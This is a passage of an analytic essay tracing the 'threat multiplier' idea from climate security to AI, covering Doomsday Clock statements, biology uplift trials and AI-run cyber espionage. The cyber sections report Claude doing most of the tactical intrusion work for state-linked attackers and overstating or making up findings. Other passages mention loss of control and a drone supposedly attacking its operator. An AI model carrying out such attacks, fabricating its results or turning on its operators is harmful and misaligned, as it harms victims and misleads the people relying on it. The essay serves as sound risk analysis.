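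Neither side of the debate disputed that the drought was severe or that Syria's government had made many enemies through its own actions. The exchange did show that the evidence falls well short of establishing that warming caused the drought and the drought caused the war. Warming may still have contributed modestly to the war. But researchers can't tell from one war whether drought and bad government interacted, because they can't observe Syria in 2011 without the drought, or the same drought under a better government.

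The nearest substitute is a neighbour with similar weather. Joshua Busby, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told Hugh (2022) that his book *States and Nature* compares such pairs to find places where similar climate impacts led to different outcomes. One chapter compares Syria with Lebanon, which also had a drought but had no civil war in 2011. Busby explains the different outcomes by how capable a state is, how many of its people it includes, and whether foreign help arrives. This comparison comes closer to testing the multiplier claim than a study of Syria alone, but it has the same problem as comparing Norway with Nigeria, because Lebanon differs from Syria in many ways.

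Most of the modest sum the UN requested to deal with Syria's drought did not arrive. Busby, Bazilian and Krampe (2021) point out in *Climate Change Must Be Tackled as a Global Security Risk* that member states provided a quarter of the request in 2008 and a third in 2009. The United States gave nothing. Other governments could have cheaply reduced the suffering the drought caused, whatever it contributed to the war.

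### Objections to the phrase

Busby is also the phrase's best-known critic. *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security* (Busby, 2020) describes it as shorthand that lets people avoid being accused of environmental determinism, the belief that nature alone decides what societies do. Busby accepts that the phrase was useful in 2007 but objects that it doesn't identify which combination of factors to worry about. If researchers can say only that "bad things go together", they can't advise anyone on how to prevent them.

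Busby and von Uexkull tried to be more specific. They looked for countries with a recent history of conflict, a large share of workers in farming and a high degree of political exclusion, then checked where water was short. Busby reports that 20 countries, many of them in the Sahel, were perennially at risk of conflict or humanitarian emergency, and that 11 of these had severe short-term water deficits in late 2018 and early 2019. He calls the measure crude, and the list isn't a test until someone checks what happened next. But an aid agency can use it to decide where to send food or income support, which it can't do with the phrase "threat multiplier". Busby also wants different lists for different hazards, since building codes may determine how many people a cyclone kills but don't matter in a drought.

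Goodman and Baudu acknowledge that scholars debate the term. They defend it mainly by pointing to its influence, quoting the view that it "set a baseline for how to talk about the issue". That is a good reason to have used the phrase in 2007, but a weaker reason to rely on it now. Busby doesn't dispute the history, and the interaction studies have since supplied some of the detail he asked for.

Another objection is that the phrase shifts blame from governments to the weather. The Conversation's *Link between climate change and armed conflict is exaggerated* (2016), a commentary on the drought study by von Uexkull and colleagues, warned against using climate change to "naturalise terrible conflicts such as the war in Syria". Blaming a drought could excuse a ruler who had neglected farmers for decades. The Environmental Peacebuilding Association's *Beyond a "Threat Multiplier"* likewise calls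 for more attention to corruption, marginalisation and unaccountable government.

The definition that Goodman and Baudu use addresses this, because it includes "other drivers of instability" alongside existing threats, and a bad government is plainly one of those drivers. Mach's panel ranked the causes in much the same spirit. The definition is sound, but a problem arises when a speaker names the multiplier without saying what it multiplied.

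Some critics also ask whose security the phrase is about. The Pacific Security College's *Climate security in a warming Pacific* argues that when governments see climate security mainly as protecting the state, they pay more attention to instability and migration than to the high consumption that heats the planet, and may sideline the people worst affected. It cites NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, which calls climate change a "crisis and threat multiplier" and promises to cut military emissions but does not address the wider economic causes. From this state-centred view, a Bangladeshi farmer whose land floods is a possible source of trouble for India. Research may reinforce the impression that affected people are a threat, since Mach and colleagues note that analysts have concentrated on places where climate led to conflict and neglected those where people cooperated. Goodman and Baudu's definition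 does little to clarify whose security is at stake, because it refers to "security risks" without specifying who bears them.

The last objection is that the phrase understates the harm climate change does directly. In their 2018 Boe Declaration, Pacific leaders called climate change the "single greatest threat" to the livelihoods, security and wellbeing of their peoples, according to Climate Diplomacy's *Risk Brief* (2021). They weren't mainly worried about war. The *Risk Brief* finds that rising seas threaten the existence of several states. It also finds that the pressures on the region aren't currently leading to high-intensity violence, although there are local tensions over land. In May 2025, according to a Parliament of Australia policy brief for 2025–26, the Pacific Islands Forum identified these routes from climate to insecurity: the maritime economy, vital needs, disasters and the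 erosion of resilience, mobility, and territorial boundaries.

Recent research on Fiji, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands supports the islanders' emphasis. The Pacific Security College's *Within and beyond our shores* reports that this research found that neither extreme temperatures nor climate-related disasters affected the risk of conflict there. Someone who took "threat multiplier" as a full description of climate risk might conclude from this that the islands are fairly safe.

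Military writers have also noticed the problem. Boulton (2022), in *PLAN E*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, proposes treating climate and environmental change as a "hyperthreat", a new type of threat in its own right. Busby (2020), in *Beyond Internal Conflict*, observes that governments working on climate security already deal with many problems other than armed conflict, such as risks to military bases.

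Goodman and Baudu could reply that their definition covers only how climate change acts on other threats and doesn't rule out its other effects. The CNA board made the same distinction by dealing with deadly heat and flooded bases separately. But people now use "threat multiplier" as a name for the whole subject, and it describes an atoll's situation poorly. An atoll's risk of war may be close to zero, and doubling that risk would account for almost none of what its people could lose if the sea makes the place uninhabitable.

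## How the phrase came to be used of AI

"Threat multiplier" came to be used of AI indirectly. The clearest link is the Doomsday Clock, whose keepers applied the phrase to online disinformation in 2020 and in 2025 described AI as making disinformation easier to spread. Governments and their advisers have often made similar claims about AI in other words, and the older term "force multiplier" is also used in place of Goodman's phrase. The exact wording matters because some of these writers treat AI as worsening old dangers, some treat it as a new danger, and several do both within a few pages.

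### Old threats and new ones

One of the most useful classifications comes from an earlier report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published in February 2018. They considered what criminals, terrorists and hostile governments might do with AI over roughly the next five years, and expected AI to change security threats in three ways.

AI would expand existing threats. A swindler who wants to trick a particular person has to research her and write a message she will believe. That takes time, so he saves the effort for rich or important targets. Software that does both lets more swindlers work faster, against people who weren't worth the trouble before. AI would also introduce new threats. Some would be attacks that no human could manage unaided, such as steering a large swarm of drones. Others would exploit the weaknesses of AI systems,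 for instance by altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make the typical attack more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

Expanding an existing threat is what a threat multiplier does. The change in character fits more loosely, since a precisely aimed attack does more damage and an untraceable one is harder to respond to. The new threats fit too, because the report's subject was malicious use and every attack in it has a human attacker. A terrorist who uses a drone swarm, for example, was already hostile before he had the drones. These new attacks therefore differ from a direct source of harm, which can begin even if no one is hostile.

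Whether AI multiplies a threat or creates one also depends on how broadly you define the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 frauds a month, and that after voice-cloning software goes on sale it has 1,100, with the extra 100 all using a cloned voice. AI has multiplied fraud by 1.1, but it has created fraud by cloned voice, because no multiplier can turn 0 into 100. Climate writers hardly face this problem, because a drought doesn't give anyone a new way of fighting.

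### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a magazine and website that Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded in 1945. Each January its Science and Security Board, which includes physicists, climate scientists and security specialists, decides how close to midnight to set the Doomsday Clock and publishes a statement explaining why. The time is the board's judgment, and nobody can calculate from it how many seconds AI accounts for. But because the board describes much the same dangers every year, changes in its wording are easy to see.

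The board described the idea in January 2019 but did not yet use the phrase. It wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019) that information warfare had "exacerbated" the threats from nuclear weapons and climate change, "amplifying risk" from these and others. Governments have always used propaganda, but the internet gave them cheap access to audiences worldwide and let them tailor messages to small groups. The board feared that people who no longer agreed on basic facts would be unable to deal with either threat. It discussed AI separately, alongside synthetic biology and computer sabotage, as a technology that was worrying in its own right. It was most concerned about weapons that decide to kill without human supervision.

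The phrase itself appeared a year later, in a statement quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 100 seconds to midnight* (2020). The board described nuclear war and climate change as "compounded by a threat multiplier, cyber-enabled information warfare". Climate change, which had been the multiplier in 2007, was now one of the threats being made worse. The 2020 announcement doesn't mention AI.

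There is some circumstantial evidence that the board knew the phrase from climate security. Ban Ki-moon, whose 2009 UN report had called climate change a threat multiplier, took part in the 2020 announcement as deputy chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. William Perry, who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors in 2019, had been defense secretary for part of Goodman's time at the Pentagon. Someone involved had probably met the phrase in its climate sense, but the announcement credits no one, and by 2020 the phrase was common enough for the board to have picked it up almost anywhere. Without a document showing that the board borrowed the phrase from climate security, its use counts as parallel.

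The board's next announcement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021), used the pandemic to illustrate the point. It argued that false cures and the politics of face masks had made it harder for governments to protect people, and that in 2020 "online lying literally killed". The virus was the baseline threat, and the lies weakened the response to it. The board didn't estimate how many additional deaths the lies had caused.

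The board's other example that year fits the phrase less well. It said that false stories about a stolen presidential election led to the riot at the US Capitol in which five people died. The country's political quarrels could count as the baseline threat, but the lies come close to being what started the violence. The board may have noticed this difficulty, since it called the state of public information a threat multiplier "at the very least". It blamed social media, search engines and mobile computing for that state, and again left AI out.

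The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *At doom's doorstep* (2022) returned to "exacerbated", this time applying it to a longer list of dangers that included COVID-19. The board seems to have regarded the two expressions as interchangeable.

### AI at one remove

After discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, disease and disruptive technologies, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) describes misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories as a "potent threat multiplier" that greatly worsens all these dangers. It adds in the next sentence that advances in AI are making false information easier to spread and harder to detect.

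Here the threat multiplier is false information, and AI increases its effect, so the arithmetic differs a little from the simple case. Suppose a country faces a baseline risk of 2%, and misinformation multiplies it by 1.5, for a total of 3%. If AI then doubles the extra risk from misinformation, the multiplier rises to 2 and the total to 4%, which is only a third higher. In a country where misinformation had no effect on the risk, AI would add nothing by this route.

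The claim also needs evidence for both of its steps. AI has to increase the amount of false information that people believe, not just the amount in circulation, and those beliefs then have to make some other danger worse. The board offered little evidence for either step. It cited reports that Chinese and Russian disinformation campaigns had attempted to subvert the 2024 American elections, but we can't infer from an attempt how many voters believed anything false as a result, or how much of the work AI had done. The mechanism is plausible, and the board explained it more clearly than most people who use the phrase, but it didn't measure the effect.

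In the same statement, the board listed AI among the dangers that it said misinformation was multiplying. It warned that terrorists or governments might use AI to design biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It also reported that armies were already using AI to choose targets in Ukraine and the Middle East, and that several countries were scaling up their use of AI on the battlefield. The press release gives more prominence to AI as a danger in itself. Dombovari (2025), in *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*, listed artificial intelligence among the factors behind the Clock's setting, between the climate crisis and infectious diseases. Only further down did he quote Herb Lin, a board member who studies cyber policy at Stanford, who described AI as an influence on other dangers, with "great potential to accelerate the chaos and disorder" in public information.

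In 2025 the board therefore held that AI was both a threat itself and a multiplier of other threats, though being listed as a danger doesn't make AI a direct source of harm. Nearly all the examples still needed somebody who already meant harm. The terrorist who uses AI to design a germ is a baseline threat, and so is the war in which an army uses AI to choose targets. The board called it "highly speculative" that AI could be an existential threat "on its own", but expected the dangers, existential or otherwise, to grow with each generation of models.

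A year later the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds and changed some of its language. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) includes "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" in its opening list of "apocalyptic dangers", beside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The board still thought AI could worsen disinformation, and it described the design of new pathogens with AI as a biological threat of "a different sort".

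The board's closest equivalent to Goodman's phrase was "threat accelerant", which it used only for politics. It applied the term to the spread of nationalistic autocracy, because autocrats cooperate less and answer to fewer people, which makes the other dangers harder to reverse. The Pentagon had called climate change an accelerant of instability in 2010, but the board's statement does not connect the two uses. The board added that autocracy is "not in itself an existential threat", a qualification it did not make about AI. Its account of autocracy is a clear description of a pure multiplier.

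The accompanying essay, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), reuses much of the previous year's text but changes some claims about AI. In 2025 the board wrote that AI-enabled distortion of public information "may be" an important factor in preventing the world from dealing with its main threats. In 2026 it wrote that such distortion "will likely remain" an important obstacle. The 2026 essay also describes the public debate about language models as being about "potential risks" instead of "possible existential risks", and it drops the sentence calling a threat from AI alone highly speculative. The board gave no reason for dropping the sentence, which might mean that it no longer believed it, or only that an editor wanted a shorter paragraph.

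One passage in the 2026 essay comes close to describing AI as a direct source of harm. American commanders have said that a human will always make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, though AI may well be part of the systems that advise that person. The board replied that relying heavily on systems whose workings nobody can inspect could still be a serious danger. A war could start without anyone being hostile beforehand, because a system gave an officer a false warning of an attack. This isn't a pure case, since the weapons would already have to exist and nuclear powers would still be rivals, but the system's mistake would be the first event in the chain.

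### Other words for it

NATO's members adopted "threat multiplier" for climate change in June 2021, but the AI strategy they published the same year introduces AI in other terms. According to its opening lines, AI offers "an unprecedented opportunity" to strengthen the alliance's technological edge, but will also "escalate the speed of the threats we face". The claim about speed is narrower than Goodman's, because a faster threat leaves less time to respond but isn't necessarily more likely, or more damaging to a defender who is just as fast.

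That sentence puts the opportunity first, and the climate documents have no equivalent. Unlike drought, AI is something most defence ministries want more of. That may be why military people use "force multiplier", which describes an advantage to the user. The same software can be one army's force multiplier and its enemy's threat multiplier, so choosing between the terms partly means choosing a side. A swindler's chatbot is likewise a force multiplier for him and a threat multiplier for his victims.

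People don't distinguish very carefully between "force multiplier" and "threat multiplier". An opinion article published by PoliticsHome (2024) described AI as "the ultimate force multiplier" while warning that Britain had less than two years before AI became a security problem it could no longer control. The article also cited a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone supposedly "killed" its human operator for interfering with its mission. The US Air Force denied that the test took place, and the officer who had described it said it was a thought experiment. Even as a thought experiment, it fits "force multiplier" badly, because a weapon that attacks its operator doesn't give the operator an advantage. It doesn't fit "threat multiplier" either, because the drone creates a new threat to the operator instead of worsening an existing one.

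Two official reports describe both roles without relying on either phrase. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on defence and competition with China, warned in its final report of 2021 that AI was transforming existing threats and creating new classes of them. This division is close to Brundage and colleagues' and has the same ambiguity, because a new class of threat may still depend on an existing enemy. The commission was chiefly worried about what hostile states and other adversaries would do with AI.

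The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, offers a more helpful division. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread adoption and include effects on jobs. Malicious use mostly fits the idea of a threat multiplier. Malfunctions include the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, in which case the system itself can be the source of the harm, even without a malicious user. The report therefore treats AI as both a multiplier and a source of threats. Academic writers also use Ord's term "risk factor". In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied it to current and near-term AI, meaning that AI could make a catastrophe from some other source more likely without being the catastrophe itself.

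### Why the phrase carries over so easily

Like the climate, AI can affect many dangers at once. A 2022 UK government defence paper defines AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that let machines do tasks which normally need human or biological intelligence. Terrorism, war and fraud all involve such tasks, so AI could plausibly affect each of them, much as the weather affects harvests, ports and army bases. Speakers who want a short term for this range of effects can borrow "threat multiplier" from climate security.

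Being general-purpose gives AI a long list of multipliers, but it doesn't determine how large they are or whether they are all above 1. In the 2026 essay, the Bulletin's board credited AI with more accurate predictions of the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, but also reported that some researchers feared its use in designing pathogens. Better predictions could help people develop medicines that reduce the damage from an epidemic. AI's multiplier for pandemics might therefore be above or below 1, depending on who uses AI and how quickly, and the multiplier could change from one year to the next.

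The phrase also gives people who would otherwise argue something they can agree on. In 2007 it allowed retired officers who doubted that industry was warming the planet to sign a report on climate change. It can do the same for people who doubt that an AI system could be dangerous by itself. The 2025 Clock statement, for example, called that danger highly speculative but still gave AI several paragraphs. Britain's most senior officer argued similarly in June 2026, in the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*. He allowed that the sceptics might be right and progress in AI might be stalling, but argued that the tools already available could transform warfare, which people can accept without agreeing on what future systems will do.

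Reaching agreement this way leaves out more for AI than it did for climate. The retired officers set aside a dispute about what was causing the warming. They could still describe all of the harm, because a flood does the same damage whether or not industry is to blame. For AI, the dispute is about whether the system can begin the harm itself. A group that sets this question aside and writes only about AI as a multiplier omits part of the possible harm, and a reader may not notice that it was ever in dispute.

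The Bulletin's board explained its doubts in 2025 by saying that any physical threat from AI must work through a link to a device that can change the physical world, or through decisions that humans make. This is true, but it is reassuring only if such links are rare. In 2019 the board had itself described computer networks that control power and financial systems and have access to more than 20 billion personal devices. It feared that sabotage of those networks could be severe enough to provoke a military response, possibly a nuclear one. The board was thinking of human saboteurs, but an AI system that could get into the same networks would have the kind of link that the board said it needed.

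## How AI adds to what hostile people can do

Misuse fits the idea of a threat multiplier better than any other danger from AI, because it begins with people who already mean harm. The harm they can do depends on their skill, time, money and helpers. If an AI system can replace some of these, more people can attempt a crime, and those who already could can attempt it more often. Each attempt may also become more likely to succeed, or do more damage when it does. The multiplier is roughly the product of these changes. If 50% more people can attempt a crime and each of them tries twice as often, the number of victims triples.

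A fraud from April 2026 shows how AI can let a small staff deceive many people. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles were personas run by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, according to the company's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. If a human worker could write 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed over 330 workers to send that many. It still hired people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Romance scams existed long before chatbots, but a shortage of labour had limited them.

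### Compared with what?

Researchers can measure this multiplier as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. They often express it as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

How much a chatbot adds to what people can do depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one untrained person in 100 can do some task unaided, ten can do it with a search engine, and 15 can do it with a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is a factor of 15 compared with no tools, but only 1.5 compared with a search engine. The second figure is the useful one for judging what AI has changed, because the first includes what people could already do with a search engine.

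Uplift can also be measured against what other AI models provide. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists whose developer used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Those users might have lost very little by not having Claude's help on a question. So the uplift from any one company's model can be small even when the uplift from all of them together is large, and a company that reports only its own model's uplift may sound more reassuring than it should.

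The type of task tested also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on on-screen tasks relevant to biological weapons. Novices with large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with internet access on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

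### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about biology is easier than doing biology experiments. In early 2025, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result is described in a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and written by one of the people who then tested whether such knowledge helps in the lab.

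That test was a randomised trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

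The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks. In that group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider and statistically significant.

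Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. The model estimated uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even some reduction in performance, but makes a tripling unlikely. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This makes luck a less plausible explanation, though the same people contributed to many of the steps.

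The trial could easily have missed an effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it is a mistake to cite those rates as proof that AI doesn't help. They are better evidence that the work is hard for beginners with or without AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

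It is also hard to say what the trial implies about newer models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Later models may give fewer wrong answers, which were an obstacle in the task involving DNA sequences, and people may get better at using them. But a better chatbot doesn't improve anyone's manual skill, and the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that a real novice would have to find. Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain".

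A large uplift in skill may not raise the risk of an outbreak by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would follow if a quarter of the risk depended on the skills that AI improves, because 1 + ¼ × (5 − 1) = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but some of the danger comes from experts or laboratory accidents, and novices' skill has little effect on either.

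All five biological cases that Anthropic has published involve working scientists rather than novices. Their research could serve medicine or weapons, and several of them have links to states. In one case, the company judged that its weaker models had given limited, mostly clerical help. In another, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and it doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. This makes them awkward examples of a threat multiplier, because a virologist who wants to make a vaccine isn't a threat to begin with, and AI that speeds up her work may also speed up the defence.

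### Spies and thieves

An AI agent can carry out a computer break-in itself, so the attacker does not need hands-on skill. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

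The operators chose the targets, built the software that coordinated the AI, and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in and what to steal. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, one to four hours of work by Claude required two to ten minutes from a human. Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

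AI's share of the work doesn't measure uplift. If AI does 80% of the work, the same staff could in theory run five times as many operations, and at 90% ten times as many. But this assumes that only staff time limited them and that the AI's work was as good as theirs. Anthropic had no way to observe how many of the 30 organisations the group would have penetrated without AI, so we can't calculate the multiplier from this case. The case still fits the multiplier idea well, since a well-resourced group of spies was already dangerous.

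By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. One Russian-speaking operation, which it linked to a known state espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for theft and extortion, stole from a software company and through it took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in part of that operation. In another breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

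CyberScoop put the conclusion more strongly, reporting that AI had "removed the skill advantage" of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. That doesn't follow from criminals' improvement alone, because state-sponsored hackers were using AI too. If AI makes both groups three times as effective, the state hackers keep the same proportional lead, which narrows only if AI helps the criminals more.

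Anthropic's examples don't show how common this misuse is. The company says they are its most notable cases, not typical ones, and it sees only the misuse of its own models that it detects. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides slightly better evidence from a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study scored each account on how dangerous its use of AI was. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Most attackers were still using AI to prepare for attacks. Only 54 accounts used it to move around inside a victim's network, and they scored about ten points above average.

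AI models have been improving quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen other benchmarks and also found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

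These tests measured what AI can do alone, so they don't show how much it adds to what a particular criminal can do. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models precisely. Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, but it started with access to the network and nobody was defending it. The test scores may therefore overstate what AI could add against any target with a competent security team. Anthropic's cyber cases involved weaker models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models, so the recorded thefts probably understate what AI could add if criminals obtained the strongest systems.

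### Beginners and experts

Whether AI helps beginners or experts more depends partly on whether one measures the relative increase in their success, the number of extra attacks or the damage done. Suppose AI raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.4% for each of 10,000 hostile beginners, and from 20% to 30% for each of ten hostile experts. The beginners have an uplift of 4 and carry out 30 more successful attacks on average, while the experts have an uplift of 1.5 and carry out one more. But if an expert's attack does 100 times as much damage as a beginner's, the one extra expert attack does over three times as much harm as the 30 extra beginner attacks.

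The evidence so far doesn't clearly show whether AI helps novices more than skilled people. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain for novices working on a screen, but only a modest and uncertain one for other novices who had to handle cells. In cyber operations, Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of his risk score, which suggests that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). This is some evidence that AI has made skill matter less, but the sample includes only attackers who were caught, and the most skilful may be the best at avoiding capture.

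One case of weapons development suggests why expertise still matters. The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* summarises several cases from Anthropic's September report, including one in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to help develop software for a guided rocket and for a planned ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. One rocket test appears to have failed, and the company had no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. Software is only part of a missile, and the group could evidently already build and launch something.

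In another case, a user in China used Claude to build software that ranked an opponent's air defences as targets, and to set up a simulation with 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked the account to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the report and opposed "smears". If Anthropic's attribution is right, the user was a defence researcher doing his job, so Claude was a force multiplier for his side and a threat multiplier for Taiwan. Neither case includes an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

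### Whether defenders keep up

People who protect computers can use the same AI models as people who attack them. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) jointly warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use. They also said that AI offers "powerful tools to strengthen defence", but that it would help defenders "over time", whereas it was already accelerating threats.

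Attackers and defenders with equal access to AI may not gain equally from it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly found weakness and a hospital needs 40 days to repair it, leaving the hospital exposed for ten days. If AI halves both times, the exposure falls to five days. But if AI cuts the attackers' time to five days while the hospital still needs 40, because it has to test every repair on old equipment, the exposure rises to 35 days. AI can make defenders much better at finding weaknesses, yet they can still fall behind if they are slow to fix them. The agencies seem to have had this problem in mind when they urged organisations to install repairs faster and to deal with systems that no longer receive them.

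AI may also help defenders limit the damage. Defenders have reported significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models, according to AISI, and they can do so before software goes on sale. Developers can also give defenders their strongest models first, though AISI expects access to spread. But there is no measurement of attack and defence together. AISI's trend covers attacks on systems with no active defence, and the Five Eyes statement contains no figures. The evidence that AI increases the number and speed of attacks is therefore clearer than the evidence that it increases the damage, which also depends on the defence.

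Defenders are less likely to keep up with attackers in biology than in software. A company can repair its software in days if it has to, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and give to millions of people.

### People who could do nothing before

Some people become dangerous only with AI's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). If he could not have made it without AI, his case raises the same problem as fraud by cloned voice. AI would have made him a ransomware seller while only slightly enlarging a trade that already existed.

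Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different mistakes. People who consider only the individual criminal will say that AI created a threat from nothing, forgetting that he wanted to commit the crime before he had the means. If they consider only the criminal trade as a whole, they will estimate the threat by multiplying what known gangs do, and miss anyone outside those gangs. The second mistake is probably worse for the police. WDBO, an American radio station, carried an Associated Press report of Anthropic's view that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible for them a year earlier. If that is right, past attackers are becoming a poor guide to who the next ones will be.

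Guru and colleagues considered a case in which an inexperienced user experimenting with an AI agent accidentally produces a working attack tool. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply the threat by the vulnerability and the impact. If the user has no hostile intent, the threat is zero, and so is the result. Guru and colleagues found this too restrictive, so they add the parts of their score instead, which means a case with no apparent intent can still get attention. The score is meant for deciding which cases to look at first and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

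The idea of a threat multiplier also fits less well as AI becomes more autonomous. A guided bomb multiplies what a pilot can do, but somebody still has to fly the aircraft. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. As operators contribute less, the outcome depends less on their abilities and more on the system's. This is still misuse, because the operators are responsible for the harm and the attack would not have happened without them. But if an AI agent broke into a network that nobody had told it to attack, there would be no hostile operator whose abilities it could multiply.

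## How AI can intensify conflict and weaken the response to danger

AI can make a danger worse even when nobody uses it to do harm. A government that buys AI to defend itself may frighten its neighbours, and a social media company that uses AI only to sell advertising may leave the public confused about a disease. In these cases AI is more like a drought, which nobody intends, than a chatbot used for fraud. The threats it worsens are old ones, mainly wars between states and emergencies that governments handle badly.

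### Less time, more trust and a weaker deterrent

Johnson argues that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by shortening the time leaders have to decide and by making it hard to see how a machine reached its advice (cited in Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*).

AI can give a leader more time to respond to an attack, or less. In a hypothetical case, a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and officers need 15 of them to work out what the radar has detected, which leaves the leader ten. Software that does the officers' work in five minutes would leave him 20. But if an enemy can use software to plan and launch an attack in hours instead of days, a leader who waits for diplomacy to work may lose his forces first.

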